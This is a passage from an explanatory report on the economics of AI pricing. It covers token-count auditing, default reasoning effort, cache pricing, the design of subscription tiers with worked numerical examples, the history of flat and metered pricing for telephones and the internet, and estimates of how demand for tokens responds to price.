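Their remedy is to charge by the character. They prove that a pricing rule removes the incentive to misreport only if the price of each token is proportional to its number of characters. "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider divides it into tokens, so the charge for it stays the same. A provider that charges $20 per million output tokens, with an average of four characters per token, could charge $5 per million characters and keep the same average profit margin. Its margin on individual tokens would vary, because a one-letter token costs about as much to generate as a twelve-letter one but would bring in a twelfth of the revenue. Chatzi and colleagues think this could discourage providers from adopting character pricing.

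The study shows that providers could overcharge in this way, but it did not examine whether any do. Even an honest provider can charge different prices for the same text. Chatzi and colleagues gave models 100 short texts per language and asked for translations, spelling corrections or rewordings, repeating each request 100 times. Sometimes a model returned the same text with a different token count. One German translation was counted as 26 tokens in one reply and 28 in another, a price difference of 7.7%. Such differences reached about 15% in German. They were more common in languages with less training data. In Turkish and Swahili, an OpenAI model gave identical answers at different prices for at least 7% of the requests.

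Chatzi and colleagues instead propose making the model always use the standard split of each word, the one used in training. In their tests this barely affected the quality or speed of the answers, and it would let providers keep charging by the token.

An outside auditor could also check the count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a test in which the auditor sends the provider one prompt at a time. For each reply, the auditor uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would normally use to write that text, then subtracts the estimate from the number the provider reported.

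The auditor then combines the differences into a score that starts at 1. After each reply, the auditor multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the reported count is higher than expected, or below 1 if it is lower. The auditor flags the provider if the score reaches 20. With an honest provider, the gains and losses balance out on average, so the score has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that high. In experiments on the same three families of open models, the test caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 replies.

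The auditor needs the model's probabilities, which companies with proprietary models are reluctant to share because competitors could learn from them. The method therefore suits open models, or a regulator with the power to demand access. It also requires comparing a token count with the text it represents, which customers can't do for most reasoning tokens because they never see them.

### Who decides how long the model thinks

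A provider can also raise a bill while reporting token counts accurately, by having the model do more work than the customer needs. This is harder to object to, because the model did do the extra reasoning and it may have improved the answer.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, measured how extra work affects bills and costs. They gave 106 programming problems to open models, which wrote either one or eight candidate solutions to each. The software delivered the first candidate that passed a set of tests, or nothing if none did. Under metered pricing, the customer pays for all the reasoning and the rejected candidates.

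For the three model set-ups with published prices, generating eight attempts at a problem instead of one multiplied the bill by 7.7 to 8.7 when the server handled one problem at a time. It only multiplied the cost of running the models by 1.3 to 2, because the chips can generate all eight at the same time. Each extra attempt was therefore very profitable.

Feng and Stiller then calculated how many attempts the suppliers would choose if the model's owner split its revenue equally with the cloud company that runs it. They compared metered pricing with a fixed price per request, set at the average of the two metered bills. For two versions of Qwen3.8, the suppliers would choose eight attempts under metered pricing and one under the fixed price, apart from one tie.

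Which outcome is better depends on what the answers are worth. With one version of Qwen3.8, eight attempts produced 19 more correct answers than one attempt, but also eight more wrong ones. In that run, the extra work was worthwhile overall if the value of a correct answer exceeded approximately

$0.10 + 0.42 × (loss from a wrong answer) + 2.97 × (cost of an hour's wait)

Suppose a job runs overnight, so the customer loses nothing by waiting, and a wrong answer does $1 of damage. The threshold is then 52 cents. Metered pricing is better for a customer who values a correct answer at $5, because a fixed price would give the supplier no reason to try again. A customer who values a correct answer at 45 cents would still buy under metered pricing, but the extra attempts would cost more than they are worth.

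The contract between the suppliers also matters. In Feng and Stiller's model, metered pricing led to no service when a fixed fee to the cloud company replaced revenue sharing. The bill for one attempt did not cover the fee, and eight attempts cost the cloud company more than the fee. The model has two levels of effort and no competing suppliers. A real customer whose bill rose eightfold might switch to another supplier.

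Many providers let users choose how much reasoning they want, which should limit the problem, but most software starts with a default that the provider picks. Anthropic set Opus 4.8 to high effort by default, which it judged the best balance of quality and user experience, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*.

Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, used game theory to work out when a default favours the seller. The provider first sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. The user can then keep the default, choose another amount or leave. More reasoning improves accuracy, but each extra token helps less than the one before. The user's ideal amount is where one more token improves accuracy just enough to justify its price and the delay.

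Users also value not having to think about the setting, so the provider can raise the default above the user's ideal until the user's loss equals the value of that convenience. If users place no value on convenience, they change any default they don't like, so the default has no effect.

Gundogan and colleagues measured how accuracy rose with reasoning for two small open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. In the baseline case for one of them, Qwen3-8B, the provider's best default amount of reasoning was higher than the user's ideal amount on all five. For a 2025 mathematics competition, the user would choose about 1,800 reasoning tokens and the provider would set about 4,200. On two benchmarks, the user would choose no extra reasoning.

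Those results depend on assumed values for a correct answer, convenience and the user's time, which the experiments did not measure. When the price of a token is well below what it costs the provider in computing and delay, the provider instead prefers the lowest default that users will accept. Flat subscriptions may create a similar incentive, since extra reasoning costs the provider money and brings in no revenue.

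### Charging for old text

Re-reading old text was the largest item in the cached bill for the 50-step task. Providers charge the same cache rate for all of it, whether it is a key instruction or a test result that became irrelevant 30 steps ago. Lu and colleagues studied whether the price should depend on how useful the text is.

Researchers asked a model questions about 100 legal contracts and changed the passage that contained the answer. Replacing it with irrelevant text of the same length lowered the quality score by 0.22, about four times the largest effect of moving it elsewhere in the document. A passage's distance from the question predicted its usefulness no better than whether it was relevant. In simulated agent tasks, deleting any one of the early results cut the success rate from 100% to 1% or less.

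The age of text is easier to measure for billing than its relevance, so Lu and colleagues simulated a price that starts at the full input rate and falls by 5% each time the model re-reads the text. Across three sets of list prices, the bill at the 99th percentile, which only the most expensive 1% of users exceed, fell by 31% to 42%. With one set, the median bill rose by 59% while the average bill fell. The average bill rose with the other two sets. A simpler tariff, with a small fixed fee and a discount for long histories, had nearly the same effect. The provider would earn more only if demand responded very strongly to price.

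Agents would often cost more under the proposal than at current prices. At Opus 5.5's rates, the re-reading in the 50-step task would cost about $7.60, against 78 cents now, because cache reads already cost a twentieth of the input price from the first re-read. Lu and colleagues also found higher costs in their simulation, where an agent that added 5,000 tokens of tool results each round cost almost twice as much under the proposal.

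Current cache prices may still be well above cost. Lu and colleagues ran a small model on a laptop graphics chip and found that answering from a cached history of about 65,000 tokens cost 237 times less than processing that history again. By comparison, cached input is 20 times cheaper than uncached input on Opus 5.5 and 40 times cheaper on Fable 5.2. The comparison is rough, because the study's figure leaves out the memory needed to store the cached history, and because a large model on data-centre chips may behave differently.

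Caching also makes it expensive to switch providers in the middle of a task. In another experiment, continuing a 100,000-token conversation from the first provider's cache cost about a twenty-fifth as much as sending it to a second provider, which had to process all of it from the beginning. This was true even though the second provider charged 44% less than the first for processing the whole conversation without a cache. The customer pays this penalty only once, because the second provider's cache holds the conversation after the first request.

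## Designing subscription tiers

Providers set the price of a flat subscription before they know how much each customer will use it or what that use is worth to the customer. Asking would not help, because customers who expected a high answer to raise their price would give a low one. Providers instead offer several plans and let customers choose. Someone who picks a $200 plan over a $20 plan values the bigger plan at least $180 more.

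### How a menu sorts customers

Economists call this self-selection. Armstrong (2016), in *Nonlinear Pricing*, surveys the theory, which also covers coffee sizes and electricity tariffs. Every customer must prefer the plan meant for them both to buying nothing and to every other plan on the menu. Light users are rarely tempted by an expensive plan, so the condition that usually matters is that heavy users must not prefer the small one. The most a company can charge heavy users for a large plan is therefore

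highest price = value of large plan − (value of small plan − price of small plan)

where both values are what the plans are worth to a heavy user. The part in brackets is the surplus that a heavy user could get by buying the small plan instead.

If the company raises the small plan's cap, adds a better model to it or cuts its price, heavy users gain more from choosing that plan, and the highest price the company can charge for the large plan falls. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), a theoretical study of chatbots that carry advertising, makes the same point that serving one group better can reduce the subscription revenue from another.

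### An example with 100 customers

Suppose a company has 100 customers, and each unit of use costs it $1. At the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier, a unit would be half a million tokens. Unit number *q* is worth 10 − 1.25*q* dollars to each of the 90 light users and 8 − 0.05*q* dollars to each of the 10 heavy users. The first few units are worth a similar amount to both groups, but a light user gains nothing from further use after 8 units, and a heavy user gains nothing after 160.

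Adding up the value of each unit gives the total value of *q* units:

light user: 10*q* − 0.625*q*²

heavy user: 8*q* − 0.025*q*²

Eight units are worth $40 to a light user, and 160 units are worth $640 to a heavy user.

The company starts with one uncapped plan at $20. Extra units are free to customers, so they all keep using the service until the next unit is worth nothing to them. The light users consume 90 × 8 = 720 units and the heavy users 10 × 160 = 1,600. Serving them costs $2,320 and the company takes in $2,000, so it loses $320.

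Next, the company caps the $20 plan at 8 units and adds an uncapped plan at $200. A heavy user would get $62.40 of value from 8 units, a surplus of $42.40 after paying $20. The uncapped plan gives them a surplus of $640 − $200 = $440, so they choose it. The light users stay on the $20 plan and lose nothing, because they never wanted more than 8 units. Costs are still $2,320, but revenue is now 90 × $20 + 10 × $200 = $3,800, so the company makes a profit of $1,480.

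Suppose the company drops the $200 plan and sells overage on the $20 plan at $3 a unit. A heavy user buys extra units until the next one is worth $3, which happens at 100 units in total. They pay $20 + 92 × $3 = $296 and cost $100 to serve, so the company earns $196 on each of them. It earns $12 on each light user. Total profit from the 10 heavy and 90 light users is 10 × $196 + 90 × $12 = $3,040. Raising the overage price would increase profit up to a maximum of about $3,380, at $4.30 a unit.

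Finally, the company replaces overage with a 140-unit plan. It stops at 140 because that is where another unit is worth exactly the $1 it costs. The remaining 20 units that a heavy user would consume for free cost $20 to supply and are worth only $10. The 140 units are worth $630 to a heavy user, who could get a surplus of $42.40 from the small plan, so the highest price is

$630 − $42.40 = $587.60

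At that price a heavy user is indifferent between the two plans, so a real company would charge slightly less to be safe. The company earns $447.60 on each of the 10 heavy users and $12 on each of the other 90 users, for a total of $5,556.

| Menu | Units per heavy user | Heavy user pays | Heavy user's surplus | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped plan at $20 | 160 | $20 | $620 | −$320 |
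| Capped plan at $20, uncapped plan at $200 | 160 | $200 | $440 | $1,480 |
| Capped plan at $20, overage at $3 a unit | 100 | $296 | $254 | $3,040 |
| Capped plan at $20, 140 units at $587.60 | 140 | $587.60 | $42.40 | $5,556 |

Light users get the same 8 units for $20 in every row. All of the added profit comes from heavy users, and most of it is surplus they used to keep. Overage pricing also wastes some value, because at $3 a unit each heavy user gives up 40 units that would have been worth $80 to them and cost $40 to supply.

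Many AI companies offer both overage and a larger plan, which gives heavy users another alternative to upgrading. If the company kept overage at $3 alongside the 140-unit plan, heavy users could get a surplus of $254 without upgrading, so the most they would pay for the large plan would fall from $587.60 to $376.

Claude's overage is probably too expensive to have much of this effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that the $20 plan's allowance is worth about $400 at API prices. A subscriber who needed $1,000 of use at those prices would pay $620 by staying on that plan and buying the rest as overage. If the $100 plan allows five times as much use, it would cover all of it for $100.

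Cutting the small plan's cap from 8 units to 7 would raise the company's profit by $166. Each light user would lose 63 cents of value, but the company would save $1 on each. The small plan would also become less useful to heavy users, so the company could charge up to about $7.60 more for the large plan.

A company with no competitors that was free to redesign both plans would sell 6⅔ units for $38.89 and 140 units for $616.67, earning about $7,667. Adding another unit to the small plan would be worth $1.67 to a light user and cost the company $1, but the company would leave it out because including it would force down the price of the large plan. If half the customers were heavy users, the best cap for the small plan would be even lower, at about 4.5 units. Armstrong describes it as a general result that the customer with the strongest demand gets the efficient amount and everyone else gets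 less than is efficient for them.

### What competition does to the top price

The $587.60 price depends on heavy users having no alternative except the same company's small plan. If a rival sold a similar 140-unit plan for $250, the company could not charge more than about $250. Two rivals with identical products would undercut each other until the price fell to $140, the cost of serving the plan.

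Customers usually prefer some companies to others, which lets each company charge more than cost. Armstrong shows that, under certain conditions, rivals still sell the upgrade from a basic to a premium product at cost and make all their profit on the basic one. In the example, the small plan is priced at $20 and earns $12. The upgrade adds 132 units, which cost the company $132, so the large plan would be priced at $20 + $132 = $152. The company would earn the same $12 on a heavy user as on a light one.

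The result holds only if everyone buys from one of the companies and a customer's attachment to a company is unrelated to how much they would pay for the upgrade. The second condition is doubtful for AI. A programmer who has built a working routine around Claude Code may be both a heavy user and reluctant to leave, and a company could charge such customers more for the upgrade than it costs to provide. The price would then fall between $152 and $587.60.

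### From many tasks to one number

The example has two kinds of customer, and the company knows what each kind wants. Real customers each use AI for their own mix of tasks, such as legal work, coding, homework and holiday planning. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2026), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, asked what menu a provider should offer such customers. In the basic version of their model, a single provider serves users who each have many tasks and value each task differently. Using more tokens on a task improves the result, with diminishing returns. The provider doesn't know how much users value their tasks, and it doesn't control which tasks they use their tokens on.

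The main assumption is what economists call a homogeneous production technology. If a user multiplies all the tokens spent on a task by some factor, the value of the result is multiplied by a fixed power of that factor, and this power is the same for every task. If the power is one half, using four times as many tokens always doubles the value.

If the value of a task is its importance times the square root of the tokens spent on it, one number describes a user's whole mix of tasks. Suppose a lawyer has two tasks, with importance 3 and 4, and a programmer has one task with importance 5. With 100 tokens, the lawyer does best by spending 36 on the first task and 64 on the second, which gives 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The programmer spends all 100 tokens on one task and gets 5 × 10 = 50. The two would also get equal value from any other number of tokens, so they would always choose the same plan,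 and the provider does not need to tell them apart.

The general formula for this index of demand, θ, is

θ = (sum of *w*^(1/(1−*k*)) over all tasks)^(1−*k*)

where *k* is the power in the technology, one half in the example. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, an earlier paper from February 2025, derived it for one specific technology, and the same steps work for any homogeneous one. A user can have a high index because a few tasks are very valuable or because there are a great many of them.

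### Why the plans are token budgets

Bergemann and colleagues found that the best plan gives users a budget to spend on any class of token, such as input or output, and charges each class against that budget at its marginal cost.

When a plan counts tokens in proportion to what they cost the provider, the user and the provider want the same mix of input and output. Suppose that output tokens cost the provider five times as much as input tokens, but a plan counts them equally. Users would ask for long answers where more background material would have helped as much, and the provider would pay for the difference. If output instead uses up the budget five times as fast, the mix that gives the user the most value is also the cheapest way to supply that value. The provider makes its profit on the price of the whole budget.

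The provider must still choose a budget and a price for each level of θ. For illustration, suppose that a budget costing the provider *B* dollars is worth 20θ√*B* dollars to a user at level θ, and that users are spread evenly between θ = 0 and θ = 1.

A larger budget for one user makes that plan more tempting to everyone with a higher index, and the provider has to leave those users more surplus to keep them on their own plans. It allows for this by treating each user as if their index were lower than it is:

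adjusted index = θ − (share of users with a higher index) ÷ (density of users at θ)

With an even spread, the adjusted index is θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1. The provider sells nothing to the lower half of users, whose adjusted index is below zero. For the others, it increases the budget until one more dollar of computing would add only a dollar of adjusted value. This gives a budget of *B* = 100(2θ − 1)² dollars and a price of 10√*B* + *B*/2 dollars.

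| User's index θ | Most efficient budget | Budget the provider sells | Price | Price per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $36 | $4 | $22 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $56.25 | $25 | $62.50 | $2.50 |
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $150 | $1.50 |

Heavy users pay more in total but less per unit, as TSE's account of the research predicts. Only the heaviest user gets the efficient amount, as in the 100-customer example.

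### Maximum-spend, minimum-spend and two-part plans

TSE lists three kinds of contract that can be optimal, and each can deliver the plan in the middle row of the table. Under a maximum-spend plan, the user pays $62.50 for credits that buy tokens costing the provider $25, and stops when the credits run out. Under a minimum-spend plan, the user commits to spending at least $62.50 on tokens priced at 2.5 times cost. They spend exactly that much, because another dollar of computing would cost them $2.50 and is worth only $1.50 to them. Under a two-part tariff, the user pays a $25 fee and then 1.5 times cost for each token. They again use $25 of computing and pay $62.50 in total.

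The contracts are not always interchangeable. A maximum-spend plan works with any set of prices, because the user cannot go past the cap. A minimum-spend plan works if the price per unit falls as plans get larger. Otherwise, customers could commit to a small plan and buy extra units at its lower rate. For a menu of two-part tariffs, the condition is stricter, and each additional unit must cost less than the one before. The prices in the table meet both conditions.

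Users in the model know what they will need, but if their needs could change during the month, the choice of contract would matter. Someone on the maximum-spend plan who unexpectedly needed more would have to stop, while users on the other contracts could continue at 2.5 or 1.5 times cost. If users needed less than expected, only those on the two-part tariff would save money.

The February 2025 paper recommended menus of two-part tariffs with a markup on every token. It modeled one provider with one base model, and used a single formula for how input tokens, output tokens and fine-tuning (extra training on the customer's own data) combine to produce value. The March 2026 version covers a wider class of technologies and replaces marked-up tokens with budgets that price tokens at cost. It also adds menus with several models and competition from open-source models.

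The abstract of the earlier paper describes "higher markups for more intensive users", but its formulas imply a lower markup on each token for heavier users, under a standard assumption about how users are distributed. In its worked example, a user with an index of 0.5 pays twice the cost of each token and the heaviest user pays exactly the cost, while the upfront fee rises with use.

The earlier paper also calculated that, in the same example, a provider would earn about a tenth more profit if it could set the number of tokens customers use for each task. This may be one reason for companies to restrict what a subscription can be used for, as Anthropic did when it stopped subscribers from using their plans with OpenClaw, though the company cited capacity.

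### Plans that ration quantity

Anthropic's plans mostly fit the model. According to Anthropic, the weekly limit on Max is five times the limit on Pro, and the limit on Ultra is ten times as high. Every paid plan includes the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. More expensive models use up the allowance faster, as expected if prices inside the budget follow cost.

The prices fit the model less well. It predicts a discount for larger plans, but at $20, $100 and $200 a month, all three plans cost $20 for each Pro-sized weekly allowance. In 2025, Anthropic did give a discount, selling 20 times Pro's usage for $200, or $10 for each Pro-sized allowance. The discount now comes as extras. Max and Ultra subscribers get priority at busy times and monthly API credits, and verified Ultra subscribers have no five-hour limit.

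Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users* reports that, at its launch in April 2026, OpenAI's $100 plan also differed from the $200 plan only in its usage limits, and that heavy users had been asking for something between $20 and $200. When those were the only two prices, anyone who valued the larger plan at $150 more than the smaller one stayed on the smaller one, because upgrading cost $180 more.

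Overage pricing is harder to reconcile with the standard model, in which the price of an extra unit falls as use grows. Once a Claude subscriber reaches a limit and switches to usage credits, the next token costs much more than the ones inside the plan. Armstrong describes a possible explanation, that customers are too confident when they predict their own use. A customer who is sure of staying within the allowance will accept a high overage price, and the seller profits if the customer then uses more.

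### Plans that ration model quality

Other limits apply to specific models, regardless of the size of the budget. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Pro subscribers can use Fable, the company's most capable publicly available model family, only by buying usage credits, while Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly limit on it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists GPT-6 Pro on the $100 and $200 plans but not on the $20 Plus plan.

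OpenAI also limits access to faster responses by tier. According to OpenAI, its Ultrafast mode is fully available on the $500 plan and works with one model on the $200 plan. Subscribers on the $100 plan cannot get it even by buying credits. On GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast uses up the plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate.

A pure token budget would not need these rules. If Fable used up a Pro subscriber's allowance in proportion to its cost, Anthropic would spend no more on a subscriber who used the whole allowance on Fable than on one who used it on Sonnet. Keeping Fable out of the plan makes Pro less attractive to people willing to pay for Max. TSE describes OpenAI's menu as combining larger allowances with better models on the higher tiers. Sellers sometimes go further and deliberately make a worse version of a product, such as a slower printer, even when it is no cheaper to make,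 and Armstrong discusses research showing that this can be profitable.

Zhong (2025), in *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services*, concludes instead that offering a worse AI model on cheaper plans would lose revenue. In Zhong's analysis, customers differ in how urgently they need an answer. For example, a reporter on deadline needs one sooner than an analyst working on next quarter's forecast. The provider can design any process for finding answers, but its computing capacity limits how fast it can work. Zhong proved that the most profitable menu gives everyone the same process, the one that a customer with unlimited access would choose, and varies only how long each customer can use it. Patient customers buy larger allowances at a lower price per unit than urgent customers do.

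This matches some of what AI companies sell, such as half-price batch jobs on the same model, but it does not explain why Fable is missing from Pro. Zhong attributes menus with several models to other causes, including the cost of training each model and specialization in different tasks. He treats urgency, the amount or value of use, and model quality as separate layers of pricing, and thinks the work of Bergemann and colleagues describes the second layer.

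Providers may also limit access to their best models because computing capacity is scarce. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, says that Anthropic, concerned about capacity, had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only at API prices. In July 2026 it kept the model in Max instead. Willison thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the original plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model.

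### Why API prices are linear

In the model, a profit-seeking provider would offer developers a menu too, with lower rates for larger commitments. But in their published API price lists, providers charge every developer the same rate per token, however many they buy. TSE explains this as a choice to put growth before profit, which leads providers toward the efficient price, marginal cost, which is the same for everyone. As evidence, TSE cites the price of GPT-4-level performance, which fell by about 90% in its first 16 months.

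Linear prices alone are weak evidence of what a company is trying to achieve. A linear price creates the most value only if it is close to marginal cost, and the estimates discussed earlier suggest that serving a token costs between a quarter and a half of its list price. Prices can also fall quickly because costs do. Armstrong gives an example in which a profit-maximizing monopolist would charge a single price per unit, well above cost, although this requires a particular distribution of demand.

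A shortage of chips makes the growth explanation more plausible. When the servers are full, the cost of a token includes what the provider could have earned by using that capacity for something else, so a list price of two to four times the average serving cost could be close to marginal cost. That price would also be very profitable, so it would serve both growth and profit.

Linear prices also discourage resale. If a provider published large volume discounts, a reseller could buy at the lowest rate and undercut the provider's standard rate for small developers. Private contracts are harder to exploit this way. In their February 2025 paper, Bergemann and colleagues expected privately negotiated deals to resemble the public prices with discounts for scale, which fits Anthropic's incentives for committed spending. The published rate may therefore be only the starting point of a schedule in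 which the largest buyers pay less, as the theory predicts.

### Competition from open-source models

The March 2026 version also examines a provider that competes with open-source models. Many companies can run these models, so competition keeps their price close to cost. According to TSE, users with low-value tasks switch to the open-source models, and users with high-value tasks stay with the provider's better model. Users in between are tempted to leave or to split their work between the two. The provider's best response is to cut prices for these users.

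The three plans in the earlier table show why the middle is vulnerable. The user with an index of 0.75 pays $62.50 and keeps a surplus of $12.50, while the heaviest user keeps $50. If an open-source model gave the middle user a surplus of $14, the provider would have to cut that user's price by at least $1.50 to keep them. It could keep the heaviest user's price the same unless the open-source model gave that user a surplus of more than $50. But a cheaper middle plan would also attract users just above it, so the provider would have to lower some of their prices as well.

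Anthropic already had a $100 plan when ChatGPT added one, so open-source models may have had little to do with what looks like a price cut for the middle of the market. In the Fable 5 case, competition affected the most expensive plans. Willison attributes this mostly to a model from OpenAI and perhaps partly to Kimi 3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Bergemann and colleagues model one leading company and a group of cheap followers, so their result does not cover several leaders competing for the same heavy users. Such competition would put more pressure on top prices, as it does on the $587.60 plan.

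The model also leaves out advertising, as Ji and colleagues point out. Their own model also has a single provider, but that provider can show advertisements on its cheaper plans. Advertising pays for useful service for some people who would otherwise get none. It also makes the middle plans worse, which lets the provider raise the price of the plan without advertisements without changing that plan.

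The single index also has limits. Under a homogeneous technology, more tokens always add value, and a user with a higher index values every token more than a user with a lower one. Neither holds in the 100-customer example, where light users want nothing beyond 8 units and value their first unit more than heavy users value theirs. In the coding experiments by Bai and colleagues, success also stopped rising as agents spent more tokens on the same problem. If real demand looks like this, two customers who want the same number of tokens may be willing to pay very different amounts for them, and a provider that sorts customers only by the size of their budget would miss the difference. The index also leaves out people's liking for flat prices, which can make a plan worth more to a customer than the tokens in it.

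## Predicting how customers respond to flat and metered prices

People often pay extra for a bill that stays the same every month. Telephone companies and internet providers learned this long before anyone sold AI, as well as how much usage falls when a company starts charging for it.

### Telephones and dial-up internet

*The history of communications and its implications for the Internet* (Odlyzko, 2000) describes how the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, tested charges for local calls in the 1970s. Most of the country had paid a flat monthly fee for unlimited local calls for over half a century. Customers in the trials could usually choose among three plans, from a cheap one with a few calls and high fees for extra ones to an expensive one with unlimited calls. Most people kept the flat rate. Typically, so did over 60% of those who made almost no calls, although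 they would have saved the most by switching. The trials angered people so much that some states passed laws to stop telephone companies from withdrawing flat plans.

Around 1990, the online services CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL charged for time online and even for individual emails. Complaints from subscribers and competition from new internet providers pushed them toward unlimited access, and in 1996 AOL adopted a flat price of $19.95 a month. Its members had complained most about the "ticking clock". One member told Steve Case, who ran AOL, that the hourly charges were cheating her. When Case checked her usage and found that she would pay more on the flat plan, she told him she didn't care.

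Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied this question in 1998 and 1999 with the Internet Demand Experiment (INDEX), which gave participants internet access and varied how they were charged for it. Varaiya (2000), one of the researchers, describes five pricing experiments, which charged by time, by volume of data, by both or at a flat rate. In some phases, participants could also pay a flat fee to avoid metered charges.

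*Providing Internet Access*, a report on the trial, called flat pricing very inefficient because it wasted resources and made light users subsidize heavy ones. It proposed selling different qualities of service at prices that reflected their cost, which it said would let customers pay less and providers earn more. Odlyzko thought the data could also support flat rates, partly because metering reduced use so sharply. Whether that reduction was good depends on how busy the network was, and the same applies to AI providers' chips.

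People also used the telephone much less in countries with metered local calls. In 1997 Americans, most of whom paid nothing extra for a local call, spent an average of 36.9 minutes a day on the phone, compared with 12.7 minutes in Britain and 10.6 in France. Telephone companies' revenue was 2.9% of GDP in the US, 2.5% in Britain and 1.9% in France. Countries differ in many other ways, so pricing may explain only part of the gap.

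### Why people prefer a flat price

Investigators traced the preference for flat prices in the Bell trials to three main causes, of which Odlyzko considers insurance the most important. A flat fee protects a family from a sudden large bill, for example when a son comes home from college and talks to his girlfriend on the phone around the clock. AI agents make this protection more valuable because the cost of a task is hard to predict, but they also make it more expensive for the provider to offer. Prepaid credits limit the bill without a flat price, and prepaid mobile phone plans became very popular for that reason.

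People also overestimate how much they use a service. In one study, email users thought they received about twice as many messages as they did. AI users have even less information about their usage, because most never see a token count.

Metered pricing is also unpleasant in itself. Customers keep wondering whether each call is worth the money, and they make fewer calls. Few people would want to decide before every chat question whether the answer will be worth about three cents.

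*Paying Too Much and Being Happy About It* (Lambrecht and Skiera, 2006) examined the same causes among customers of an internet provider, and called the dislike of a running meter the taximeter effect. Many customers were on a flat plan when a metered plan would have cost them less, and a smaller group overpaid on a metered plan. Customers who overpaid on a metered plan were much more likely to leave, while those who overpaid on a flat plan were not noticeably more likely to.

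If AI subscribers behave similarly, a light user who asks ten questions a day on a $20 plan probably won't cancel, even though paying through the API would save money. An unexpectedly large metered bill is more likely to drive a customer away.

American mobile phone companies grew rapidly even though they charged by the minute from the start, at an average of about 25 cents in 2000. Odlyzko argues that people accept complicated prices for expensive or infrequent purchases, such as airline tickets, but want simple prices for cheap things they buy many times a day. By that rule, chat suits a flat price, while customers would more readily accept a meter for an agent task that costs several dollars and replaces an hour of work. Even so, mobile phone companies moved toward large monthly blocks of minutes after AT&T introduced them in 1998, and average local calling rose from 130 to 180 minutes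 a month over the following year.

A flat price can also earn more than a metered one from customers who don't particularly prefer it. Odlyzko imagines an internet user who wants two megabytes a month from each of ten websites. The first site is worth 40 cents to her, the next 80 cents and so on up to $4, for a total of $22. A provider that charges by the megabyte can collect at most $12, because a price low enough to sell her the less valuable sites undercharges for the others. A flat monthly fee can collect the full $22.

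This works only if the provider guesses her limit correctly, since she would refuse a fee of $25. The extra traffic must also cost almost nothing to carry. If each megabyte cost 90 cents to supply, the flat plan would make a profit of $4, while the best metered price, $1.60, would make $4.20. Supply costs matter much more for agents than they did for web pages, so the argument is weakest for the heaviest AI users.

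### What happens as an allowance runs out

Most AI subscriptions charge a flat price only up to a usage limit. Nevo, Turner and Williams (2016) studied a similar arrangement in *Usage-Based Pricing and Demand for Residential Broadband*, in which subscribers paid a monthly fee that included a data allowance and paid extra for anything beyond it.

Under a plan with a monthly allowance and overage charges, a gigabyte downloaded on the first day of the month doesn't immediately add to the bill, but it uses up allowance that the subscriber may want later. Its effective price is the overage price multiplied by the chance of running out. If overage costs $3 a gigabyte and the subscriber has a 20% chance of exceeding the allowance, the effective price is 60 cents. It falls to zero on the last day of the month if plenty of allowance is left, and rises to $3 once the allowance is gone.

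Nevo and colleagues found that subscribers responded to these changes. They used the responses to estimate how much different people valued different amounts of data, then simulated other price plans. In the simulations, charging for usage eliminated low-value traffic.

Claude's limits reset every five hours and every week, so the effective price of a request rises and falls much more often than it did for broadband. A programmer who has used most of the weekly allowance by Wednesday has a reason to save the rest for important work. One with 40% left an hour before the reset may as well start a job that might not be useful. Limits therefore discourage waste mainly among subscribers who expect to reach them.

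### How demand for tokens responds to price

A price cut can raise a model's sales because customers switch to it from other models or because they use more AI in total. Most published estimates of this effect mainly measure switching.

Many of them also use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells API access to hundreds of models. Developers can switch models there by editing one line of text. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude, so OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most.

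In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a model marketplace. They work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They compared models at different prices and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and concluded that demand is relatively insensitive to price.

Better models usually cost more, which hides much of the effect of price on use. In the same data, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro cost almost 1,000 times as much per token as IBM's small Granite 4.0 Micro and was used about three times as much. Raising Granite's price would not have made it more popular, so a provider can learn very little from this comparison about what would happen if it changed the price of one of its own models.

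Measuring how customers respond to prices requires price changes for the same model, as Fradkin (2025) points out in *Demand for LLMs*. His study looked at new releases instead, using OpenRouter's traffic from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, with no obvious change for rival models. When Google released the cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, its use grew quickly with no visible drop for any comparable model, which suggests that it attracted new use.

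In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) held quality constant by comparing companies that host the same open-source model at different prices. They estimated short-run price elasticities just above one, so a host that cut its price by 10% would handle a little over 10% more tokens. But some of the extra tokens would come from other hosts, and OpenRouter automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts. Total use must therefore respond less to price, and Demirer and colleagues see little scope for lower prices to increase total spending in the short run.

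The newest estimates come from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, whose data run to October 2026. They estimated how price affects a model's share of OpenRouter traffic in several ways, including comparing models of similar measured capability and tracking models whose own list price changed. They also inferred customers' price sensitivity from profit margins, since a company whose customers barely reacted to price could earn more by raising it. This last method assumes that companies maximize profit, so it overstates price sensitivity if they are keeping prices low in order to grow.

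| Source | Comparison | Elasticity (size of the response) |
|---|---|---|
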